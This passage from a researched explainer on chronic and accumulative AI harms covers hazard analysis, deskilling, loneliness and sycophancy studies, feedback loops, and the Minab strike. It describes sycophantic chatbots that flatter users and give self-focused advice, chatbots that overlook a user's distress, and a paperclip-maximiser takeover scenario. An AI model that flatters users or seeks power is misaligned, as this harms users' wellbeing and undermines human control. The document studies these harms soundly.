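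Trajectory neglect is a good reason to study chronic harm, but it does not show how much chronic harm exists. Showing that people underestimate a harm requires knowing its true size, and poor visibility is no evidence that a harm is large. Li and colleagues make the more modest claim that harms may be "less visible without being less significant".

They also accept that a change in a user is not in itself harmful. People often ask for advice because they want to change, and a good tutor should leave a pupil more confident after a year. Even growing distrust of a partner can be good for someone if the partner is violent. An analyst therefore has to say which outcome would be bad, for whom and why, before treating a trend as a hazard.

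### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) makes a related distinction between two paths to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. On the *decisive* path, an abrupt, large-scale event causes the catastrophe. The standard example is an imaginary superintelligent AI that takes over the world's resources to make as many paperclips as possible. On the *accumulative* path, smaller disruptions gradually weaken the systems that societies depend on, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

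The paperclip AI has access to every important system, its effects spread rapidly, and each success gives it more power to pursue the same goal. The accumulative path involves many AI systems, each connected to only part of society. Their harms start locally and then affect one another. For instance, false news weakens trust in a government that is also trying to calm a financial market.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2035. Convincing fakes and mass surveillance have worn away people's trust, criminals break into household devices, and trading algorithms have made markets unstable. Cyber attacks then bring down power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash the unstable markets, and distrusted governments can't organise a response.

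The cyber attacks in this scenario are acute events that cause a collapse because of earlier chronic damage. The scenario is an extreme example of the UK Government's point about how acute and chronic risks interact. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a slower path in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and politics as AI systems become more capable. It cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 warning that near-term choices could determine whether humanity ends in a slow "whimper".

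*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes this slower path as a chain that starts from a hazard, AI's ability to do useful work. Capable AI comes into wide use and displaces workers, who then cannot afford basic necessities. Because this ability is largely desirable, most of the controls have to come later, in how society introduces AI and provides for people. Under Leveson and Thomas's rule, however, capable AI is no more a hazard than an aircraft in flight. A better statement of the hazard would be "People who have lost their work to AI have no other income", because a society can avoid that state and still use AI.

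One objection to Kasirzadeh's argument is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, and cites how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads quickly, but not that the damage would be permanent. Another objection is that nobody can predict how so many small disruptions will combine. Kasirzadeh answers that a complex model is more realistic, and proposes testing it with computer simulations. Until somebody runs them, the accumulative path has no estimated probability or agreed threshold. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to consider it less likely than the decisive path, but that isn't a reason to consider it likely.

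Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that feedback in Kasirzadeh's scenario only makes things worse, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In practice, people notice what is happening, organise and demand new laws, much as the chatbot user in the model might cut back after a friend's remark. Kasirzadeh mentions in a footnote that corrective feedback may stop working beyond some threshold, but the scenario itself includes little corrective feedback. Jedlička doesn't assume that people's reactions would make society safer, since conflict over AI, or over what people expect it to become, could also cause serious disruption.

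### What a hazard analysis has to change

An analyst applying STPA to the chatbot in the usual way could easily overlook the person who keeps asking about the disagreement, because no single answer looks unsafe. Each of STPA's four steps needs some adjustment.

In the first step, the analyst should state losses over a period and against a comparison. If the loss is written as "A user suffers psychological harm", people will look for a terrible answer from the chatbot. They will look at the whole year if it is written as "After a year of regular use, a user has lost friendships that similar people without the chatbot have kept". The hazard is then a state that builds up over time, in which the user comes to consider only the explanation the chatbot confirms. The system boundary has to include the user, or the analysis will miss this change.

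The control diagram in the second step needs both a fast loop and a slow one. The fast loop is the exchange of answers and replies within a conversation. In the slow loop, which runs over weeks, the answers may change the user, who decides how often to come back and what to ask. The slow loop also includes whatever the chatbot remembers between sessions, and the developer, who adjusts the chatbot in response to feedback. If that feedback consists of users' ratings, the developer may form a wrong process model, because people can enjoy constant agreement while it harms them.

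The third step is the most awkward. STPA does include actions that go on for too long, but only for continuous actions, and an answer is over once the chatbot has given it. The analyst can treat the whole practice of agreeing with the user as one continuous action, or can put the history into the context:

> The chatbot (controller) gives (way) another confirmation of the user's account (action) after confirming it in most conversations for a month and raising no other explanation (context), which leads the user to stop considering other explanations (hazard).

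The month is only an example, and the analyst would need evidence to choose a limit. Omissions also need to be judged over time. A chatbot does nothing wrong by failing once to suggest talking to the friend, but it may be at fault if it goes a month without suggesting it. A cap on use would be a crude remedy, because repetition also helps people learn and gives them support. Li and colleagues add that shorter conversations would not correct a mistaken assumption in the chatbot's memory or reveal a hidden commercial aim behind its advice.

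A fault tree is harder to adapt. The analyst could make "x passes 3" the top event, but the events beneath it would be 460 ordinary answers, none of them a failure, and a standard tree cannot show that part of the effect fades each day.

For a chronic harm, the loss scenario in the fourth step describes how the harm develops over time. For example, a user might start by asking a chatbot a few questions, find it easier to talk to than a friend, come back more often and see less of other people. At each stage, the analyst should ask what would normally have corrected the trend and whether the chatbot has weakened that correction.

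Somebody also has to collect feedback about people, not just outputs. Li and colleagues distinguish between the system's behaviour (it keeps agreeing), the pattern of use (the user asks for more advice) and the outcome (the user is less satisfied with human relationships), and evidence of one is not evidence of another. Developers can use simulated users to test whether a chatbot becomes more one-sided over a long series of conversations, but a simulated user's distress does not show that a person would be distressed. To show that, researchers need to measure real people before and during use, and compare them with other people.

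Such studies are expensive and could delay useful products, so Li and colleagues would ask for more evidence about a permanent personal adviser than about a tool for one isolated task. Privacy is also a concern, because spotting a harmful pattern may require keeping the conversations that a user would least want kept. A developer who built a psychological profile of every user to protect them would create a new hazard, so the monitoring needs its own place in the control diagram and its own list of unsafe control actions.

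## What studies show about chronic harm from AI use

Since 2025 several teams have followed people over time to find out whether using AI gradually changes them. They have studied doctors' skills, loneliness and the effects of AI that constantly agrees with its users. The average effects were mostly small, but most of the experiments lasted a month or less, so they can't rule out harms that take years to develop.

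### Loss of skill

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Some hospitals use an AI tool that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and a doctor who gets used to the marks might search less carefully without them.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for deskilling at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. As part of a trial, the tool was on for some days and off for others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the tool arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without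 the tool in the three months after. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the centres room for patients from the waiting list, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds the season as a possible explanation. The largest fall was at the centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, and unusually high rates tend to fall back toward the average even without AI.

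In the same three months, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the tool switched on. If they had only lost the ability to manage without the tool, this rate should have been at least the 28.4% they had achieved unaided before. An earlier trial of the device found a relative improvement of about 20%, which would have raised the rate to about 34%. The gap between 28.4% and 25.3% could be chance, but it suggests that something, such as the mix of patients, may have affected every examination. However, a doctor who had stopped searching carefully would also do worse with the tool on, because it can mark only what the camera shows.

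Budzyń and colleagues also conclude that if doctors who use AI get worse at working without it, a trial that compares their assisted and unassisted examinations will exaggerate the tool's benefit. At the Polish centres, AI seemed to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but both rates were lower than the rate before the centres introduced it.

A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any type) of 5 millimetres or more:

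| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the tool. Their rate was higher in the last phase than in the first, mainly because the three doctors with the lowest starting rates did few examinations in the last phase. This increase almost disappears after adjusting for differences between doctors. The group also had about 17 months of extra practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a substantial loss.

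Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors still had the tool on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would be reassuring for a hospital that gives up its AI tool, but less so for one whose tool breaks down for a day, because its doctors, like the Polish ones, would be used to the tool's marks and suddenly have to work without them.

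In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall to the camera. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this shift harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend separately auditing performance with and without AI and scheduling regular practice with it off. The Polish team replied that its study was meant only to generate hypotheses.

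Detection is also only a stand-in for cancer, the loss that matters. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed in Poland (0.062 before and 0.063 after), although the study was too small to support firm conclusions about them. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that AI-assisted detection reduces bowel cancer cases or deaths. Nobody has shown that AI-related loss of skill increases cases or deaths either.

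### Loneliness and emotional reliance

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 Americans to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The participants had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked the main AI sites.

Loneliness fell slightly more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, by 0.10 *standard deviations*, a unit based on how widely people differ from one another. When two groups differ by this much, a random person from the less lonely group is less lonely than a random person from the other about 53 times in 100. The two-week group also met more people in person (0.18 standard deviations), but their mood and general well-being did not detectably change. Two weeks after they were free to use AI again, the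 difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

Dropout could explain part of the difference between the groups. About 26% of the one-day group left before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. If the people who left the one-day group were those whose loneliness was easing, their absence would exaggerate the difference. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for dropout, but could adjust only for what they had measured. Participants also knew what they had given up, and those in the two-week group were paid $80, compared with less than $6 for one day. Some may have made a special effort to see friends.

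Zhao and colleagues think that AI displaces contact with other people. Some participants described asking relatives or colleagues for help they would normally get from AI, such as a recipe or ideas for work. If that explains the result, the harm comes from conversations people didn't have with each other, so a tester could read every ChatGPT answer without finding it. The effect was larger for people who had held an account longer, but it did not depend on how many minutes a day they used AI.

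*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. People who talked for longer ended the trial lonelier, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The associations were small, with coefficients of 0.03 for loneliness and 0.10 for dependence.

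The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different topics, but participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might well have talked to ChatGPT more and felt lonelier, even if ChatGPT had no effect on them. On average, participants became slightly less lonely, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain this. Voice users seemed less lonely than text users who talked for the same time, but people given a voice chatbot tended to talk for longer, so matching them by time loses some of the benefit of random assignment.

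A companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used automated classifiers to look for emotional content in more than 3 million conversations. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of it. This suggests that averages hide large differences between users, which matters because in the accumulation model described earlier, the heaviest users are the ones who come to harm.

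### Warm chatbots and companions

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, to create versions ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with different versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

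In the first conversation, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points. Attachment did not fade in the same way. Averaged over the month, users of warm versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and afterwards they were about 6 points more eager to seek AI companionship. Developers usually train chatbots on ratings of single conversations, when warmth appeals most, so those ratings overstate how much people will like a warm chatbot after a month.

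Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern seen in addiction. Giving people a warm version instead of a cold one led to about one more person showing the pattern for every 23 people, or one for every 11 among those who also discussed emotional topics. But the researchers judged wanting by only about four weekly ratings of sadness per person, so chance alone would put some people in this group. The average rise in sadness also came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and most people would not call that kind of sadness an addiction.

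The trial found no effect of warmth on mental health. For emotional health, which combined anxiety, depression and well-being, the estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. This interval makes even a modest average effect over four weeks unlikely, so the result is stronger evidence than a null result from a small trial. However, the trial compared warm chatbots with cold ones, not with having no chatbot.

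People who discussed emotional topics with an AI ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics with one. They were no worse off than a separate group who had only one conversation, so they may have missed a benefit rather than suffered harm.

The evidence on chatbots designed as companions is mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. A trial of that size would probably miss an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found.

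*Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a survey of 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, and a second survey of 439 of them about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users had less contact with people. But participants chose to use the chatbot themselves, and fading friendships may lead someone both to turn to a chatbot and to feel worse. Almost two-thirds of the original group did not take the second survey, and the researchers could correct for this only statistically.

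Companions can also help, at least for a while. Li and colleagues cite studies in which people felt less lonely just after using one. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reviews similar findings and reports that the relief is greatest when users feel heard. It also describes research in which lonely people turned to a companion and then drifted further from their friends. Both findings can be true because a person can feel better after every conversation and still be lonelier after a year. A developer who measured only how users felt at the end of each conversation would miss that increase in loneliness.

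### Agreement, judgement and advice

A *sycophantic* chatbot flatters its users or agrees with them when it shouldn't. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments on its immediate effects. After a single conversation, people in one experiment were less willing to consider their own part in a conflict, and people in the other held more extreme political views.

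Ibrahim and colleagues ran five studies using versions of GPT-4o. In one, 592 people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic version or a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides. Afterwards, the sycophantic group expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the problem (0.18 standard deviations) and were more inclined to feel that they had talked about it enough (0.26).

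The researchers tested for lasting effects in a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of the chatbot. At the end, the sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as before but were less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale (a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). They also felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, which accounted statistically for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction.

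The trial compared the agreeable chatbot with a neutral one, so the result alone can't show whether agreement made people less satisfied or neutrality made them more so. Satisfaction was also an exploratory measure, not one of the trial's main outcomes. The researchers chose topics on which agreement was likely to do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so everyday use might have weaker effects. But the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations, and one that did might have stronger effects.

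The trial found no lasting effect on judgement. After three weeks, the sycophantic group were as intellectually humble as the neutral group and did not rate themselves more highly against the average person. In a separate study of 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more than a neutral conversation did. This seems to disagree with the earlier experiment on conflict, possibly because the comparisons differed. A neutral chatbot doesn't argue with the user, whereas some earlier studies compared an agreeable chatbot with an ordinary or challenging one, so part of the effect they measured may have come from being challenged.

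People may choose the sycophantic version anyway. When 500 people tried all three without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. A developer therefore can't rely on users to avoid it.

Both research groups also found signs that people come to rely on AI for advice. By the end of the three weeks, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from friends and family. In the British trial, people who discussed emotional topics scored higher for reliance than people who discussed politics, and the gap grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Some of that gap is to be expected, because the measure included acting on the chatbot's advice, and a debate about government policy gives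 people little advice to act on.

Neither trial tested whether people who relied on the advice made worse decisions, or became worse at making decisions alone. Whether turning to a chatbot more often harms anyone depends on how good the advice is and what it replaces. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the sycophantic version's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others, which is a reason for concern, but they did not track what happened to the people who took it.

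### Deaths and lawsuits

Lawsuits against AI companies concern much graver harm. One, reported by NBC News in 2024, alleges that Character.AI is responsible for the suicide of a teenager in Florida. In 2025 *The New York Times* reported on a suicidal teenager who had confided in ChatGPT. Ibrahim and colleagues cite that report as evidence that even one conversation with a sycophantic AI can make self-harm more likely, but a newspaper account of one person can't establish this. Kirk and colleagues report that companies have urgently changed their safeguards after lawsuits over the deaths of young users. These changes are not evidence that the allegations are true, since a company may improve its product whatever caused a death.

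A death after months of use combines an acute event with a possible chronic cause, and the two need different evidence. If a family alleges that a chatbot ignored a plain statement of suicidal intent, investigators can check the conversation logs. If the family alleges that months of use isolated the person from everybody else, the logs contain only part of the evidence. Investigators would also need to know how the person was before they started using the chatbot, who else they were talking to and what would probably have happened without it.

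The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes early research suggesting that chatbots can worsen existing mental health problems, for example by encouraging delusional thinking. But people may also use chatbots more as they become ill, so heavy use before a death could be a cause, a symptom or both. Fang and colleagues cite research in which chatbots helped prevent suicide. Researchers can't tell from a count of deaths whether chatbots caused or prevented suicides, because with hundreds of millions of users, some people will die by suicide after using a chatbot that had no effect on them, and others may be alive because of one.

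The trials described above can't settle the matter either, because they are too small to detect a rare harm. The same international report gives OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of possibly heightened emotional attachment to it. A trial of 2,028 people would include about three such users. Among the 400 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in early 2025, the same percentage would be 600,000 people, although most of them may never come to serious harm.

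Researchers usually study rare harms by starting with people who were harmed and looking back at what they were exposed to. They could compare the chatbot histories of people who attempted suicide with those of similar people who did not, and check whether heavy use began before or after each person's health declined. They would need the companies' records and strict protections for them. An analyst using STPA needn't wait for the result, because they only have to establish whether a chatbot could contribute to a death. In Fang and colleagues' trial, automated classifiers flagged about 4% of messages from one voice chatbot for overlooking a user's distress and not suggesting that the user contact another person. The classifiers make mistakes, but a developer can already work on reducing such responses.

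### Trials that could settle more

A better test of skill loss would randomly assign doctors, rather than days, to work with or without AI for a year. Researchers would compare the two groups on unassisted examinations during the year and again after taking the AI away, to see whether skill declines and whether it recovers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 25%, they would need about 3,400 unassisted examinations in each group. In practice they would need more, because examinations by the same doctor tend to have similar results.

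To study loneliness, researchers could repeat the experiment by Zhao and colleagues with a comparison group paid the same amount to give up something else, such as online video. That would separate the effect of losing AI from the effect of giving up a habit for money. Running it for a year would be difficult because each participant would cost $2,080 at $40 a week, and even in the two-week version, 19% of those who finished had broken the rules.

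Developers could run a longer trial more easily. With users' consent, they could randomly vary how warm or agreeable a chatbot is and survey those users after six months and a year. They could also ask a friend or partner, without revealing which version the user had, whether the user had become harder to reach or quicker to take offence. To study judgement, they could give users new problems to solve without the chatbot, much as the Polish researchers studied doctors on days without AI. Such a trial would not show how people would fare without a chatbot, but it would test the effects of choices that developers control.

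Comparisons with people who have never used AI will become harder because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, there are fewer of them every year. Researchers will increasingly have to study what happens when people stop using it. Stopping may not reverse the effects of starting, since someone who lost touch with a friend over two years of use may not renew the friendship within two weeks of stopping.

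## How deployment changes the system that was analysed

Designers usually finish their hazard analysis before they release a system. Once people use the system, they change how they work in response to it. They give it new tasks, and their changed behaviour becomes part of its new training data. Other AI systems may also start to act on the same patients, calendars or budgets. After a year, the analysis may no longer describe the system in use.

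### Predictions that change the data

Suppose a lender uses a model to predict which borrowers will pay late, and charges those borrowers more interest. The extra interest makes it harder to pay on time, so some of them pay late because the model predicted they would. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar example to introduce *performative* predictions, which influence the outcomes they predict.

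Developers normally train a model on some past cases, test it on others and expect similar results after release. This is reasonable if future cases come from the same distribution as past ones, whichever model is in use. With performative predictions, the distribution depends on the model. Let θ stand for the model's parameters (the numbers it has learned) and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results when people act on that model. The model's *performative risk* is its average error on the cases it helps to produce:

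PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z ~ D(θ)

Z is one case, such as a borrower and whether they paid late, ℓ measures the model's error on that case, and E is the average over all cases. Because θ appears twice, changing the model changes both its errors and the borrowers' behaviour. "Risk" in this formula means only prediction error and excludes any harm to the borrower.

Developers often respond to shifting data by retraining on newer cases. Suppose 70% of a group would pay late if the lender charged everyone the same, and each percentage point by which the predicted rate exceeds 50% raises the actual rate by a quarter of a point. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic follows an example by Perdomo and colleagues.

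| Version of the model | Predicted to pay late | Actually pay late |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 75% |
| Second | 75% | 76.25% |
| Third | 76.25% | 76.56% |
| After many rounds | 76.67% | 76.67% |

An auditor comparing the last two figures would find no error, although about seven in every 100 borrowers now pay late only because of the extra interest.

Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*, since retraining it changes nothing. They prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if the error measure is smooth and bowl-shaped and

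ε < γ / β

The sensitivity, ε, is how far the distribution of cases can move for each unit of change in the parameters. The curvature, γ, is how sharply the loss function bends where it is flattest, and β limits how fast its slope can change as the parameters or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if this number is below 1. In the lending example, each round reduces the distance to a quarter of what it was.

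If people react too strongly, retraining may never settle. For example, if a navigation app predicts that a road will be clear, and every driver takes it, the road jams. The retrained app then predicts a jam, every driver avoids the road, and it is clear again. The theorem also requires the model's error to be bowl-shaped in its parameters, which is not true of a large neural network. The framework further assumes that a given model always produces the same distribution, which rules out people who learn how to game it.

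Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model's performative risk can also be far from the lowest possible, and they develop ways to minimise that risk directly. Doing so could be worse for the borrowers. A prediction of 90% would raise the share who pay late to 80%, but the average squared error would fall from 0.179 to 0.170, because a group in which most people pay late is easier to predict.

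Some predictions are meant to change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting a medical condition in order to prevent it. If the sepsis alert described earlier prompts a doctor to treat a baby before sepsis develops, the hospital's records may show an alert but no sepsis. A model retrained on those records could learn that such babies are safe and stop issuing alerts for them.

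### Predictive policing

A model can also distort the record of the world without changing the world. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, illustrate this with an imaginary urn of coloured balls. One police officer covers two areas, A and B. Each morning the officer draws a ball, visits the area that matches its colour and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour to the urn.

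Suppose crime is equally common in both areas, and the urn starts with one ball for each. If the officer finds the first crime in A, the urn holds two balls for A and one for B. The officer now goes to A two days in three, so the next recorded crime has a two-thirds chance of being in A as well. If it is, A's share of the patrols rises to three-quarters. Before any crime is recorded, A's long-run share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. There is therefore an even chance that one of the areas will end up with more than three-quarters of the patrols, although both have the same amount of crime.

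Old records make the share steadier but no more accurate. An urn that starts with 60 balls for A and 40 for B will usually settle somewhere between 50% and 70% for A, whatever mistakes or prejudices produced the original counts. The officer records nothing in the area that the officer did not visit, so more data does not bring this estimate closer to the truth, although the designers may have expected it to.

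Now suppose an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. In proportion to crime, B should get 52.4% of the patrols, but Ensign and colleagues prove that it eventually gets all of them. This can take a very long time when the rates are so close. Starting from 50 balls each, B's share would reach 60% after roughly 7,000 recorded crimes, and 90% only after more than a trillion. In a real police force, early luck would affect the split of patrols far more than this slow drift.

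The runaway feedback is faster when crime rates differ more between areas and the system discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with starting counts of 609 and 379 and estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day. Each ball in their urn model had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, to imitate software that uses only recent data. Based on its crime rate, the first area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but its share approached 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

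Residents' reports help because they can come from areas that no officer has visited. If the system gives reports and discoveries equal weight, the paper's formula puts the first area's share at about 60%, close to 56.7%. This assumes that residents of both areas are equally likely to report crime. Another correction proposed in the paper discards more of the discoveries from heavily patrolled areas. If officers spend 90% of their days in A, the system keeps 10% of the crimes they find there and 90% of those they find in B. With equal crime rates, the two areas then contribute equally.

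The Oakland results come from a simulation, so they are evidence that such a feedback loop can arise, but they don't measure what any police force did. The urn model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, the predictive model's output changes how much crime occurs as well as how much is recorded.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

In lending and policing, the data went wrong after release. Social conditions can also enter a model before its designers write any code, through the quantity they choose to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the American health-care model described at the start, which used each patient's costs as a proxy for how ill they were.

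Patients with the highest scores qualified automatically for a programme of extra care. At the threshold score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, and White patients had 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified, but would have made up 46.5% if the programme had selected people by their health.

Suppose two patients each need $10,000 of care a year. One gets all of it, and the other gets only $7,000 worth because the clinic is far away and the patient can't take time off work. A model that predicts costs perfectly will rank the second patient as less ill. More data or a better model would only reproduce the difference more exactly. Ranking patients by predicted cost wrongly assumes that a dollar of spending represents the same amount of illness in everyone, and comparing predicted costs with actual costs can't test that assumption.

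The developers could instead predict a measure of health, such as the number of chronic conditions. This would reduce the problem but not remove it, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor also has fewer diagnoses on record.

### How people and organisations adapt

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) uses the term *integration harm* for harm from a system that works as intended but doesn't suit the place where people use it. One example is ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire and alerts the police. After Chicago adopted it in 2016, it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before. Officers then took longer to respond to emergency calls from the public and were less likely to make an arrest. An analysis of the detector alone would cover missed shots and false alarms, but it would treat the officers' time as part of the environment and assume that there was enough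 of it.

People also change how carefully they check a system's output. A testing company used voice recognition to catch people who sat an English test on behalf of immigrants to the UK. As a safeguard, two members of staff had to agree before the company declared a flagged result invalid. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings, which should have raised doubts about its accuracy. The reviewers nevertheless declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government cancelled thousands of visas. Hoffmann suggests that the reviewers trusted the software too much and took its result as their starting point. If so, their judgements were not independent of the software or of each other.

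Sometimes the pressure comes from the institution. NarxCare gives American doctors a score for each patient's risk of misusing opioids, and its maker says the score should only inform their decisions. But many states require doctors to consult the program before they prescribe controlled drugs, and in some states the police can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear for their licences follow the score, and some patients in severe pain go without medicine they need. The score has in effect changed from an adviser to a controller, as the sepsis alert did under stricter hospital rules.

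It is hard to say how common integration harm is. In a random sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database, Hoffmann linked 89 to errors, malfunctions or bias in the AI, which was the largest category. But the database relies on news reports, and Hoffmann suspects that it underrepresents integration harm, which is less newsworthy.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, and Iranian state media reported 182. The US military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combines data from radar, satellites, drones and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, and proposes which unit should strike a target and how.

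Maven lets staff plan in minutes what used to take hours or days. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it helped US and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, although staff had presumably prepared many of the targets in advance.

Most of what is known about the causes comes from unnamed officials. The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) relays American reports that the US had identified the site as military years earlier (*五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭*, 2026). Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent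 information.

According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's review also reportedly blamed cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. Whoever made those cuts may not have had Maven in mind, but they removed people who might have caught its users' mistakes.

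A Palantir spokesperson said that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. Some officials say the fault was human, a view reflected in the headline of Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Former officials told O'Connor that AI systems in the war had largely performed as programmed, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

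Maven could have worked as its makers intended and still have contributed to the deaths. If the reports are right, some users believed the software would check the age of the data, while its supplier considered that the customer's job. Each side could have analysed its own part competently and still left the check outside its system boundary. The faster pace then left less time to notice that nobody was checking.

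The accounts imply different remedies. If the target-development software displayed warnings and officials ignored them, more warnings would achieve little, and the military would have to slow down or forbid strikes on unchecked targets. If staff were relying on a warning that Maven was never designed to give, somebody should build one or tell them that it doesn't exist. Both could have happened, in different offices.

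The official findings would help settle this. Investigators submitted them to Central Command in April, according to the American broadcaster KEYT, and an official attributed the later delay to a need to look further into failures that went back years. On 23 October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) described the AI's role as unresolved, and the findings were still unpublished on 26 November.

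### AI agents in teams

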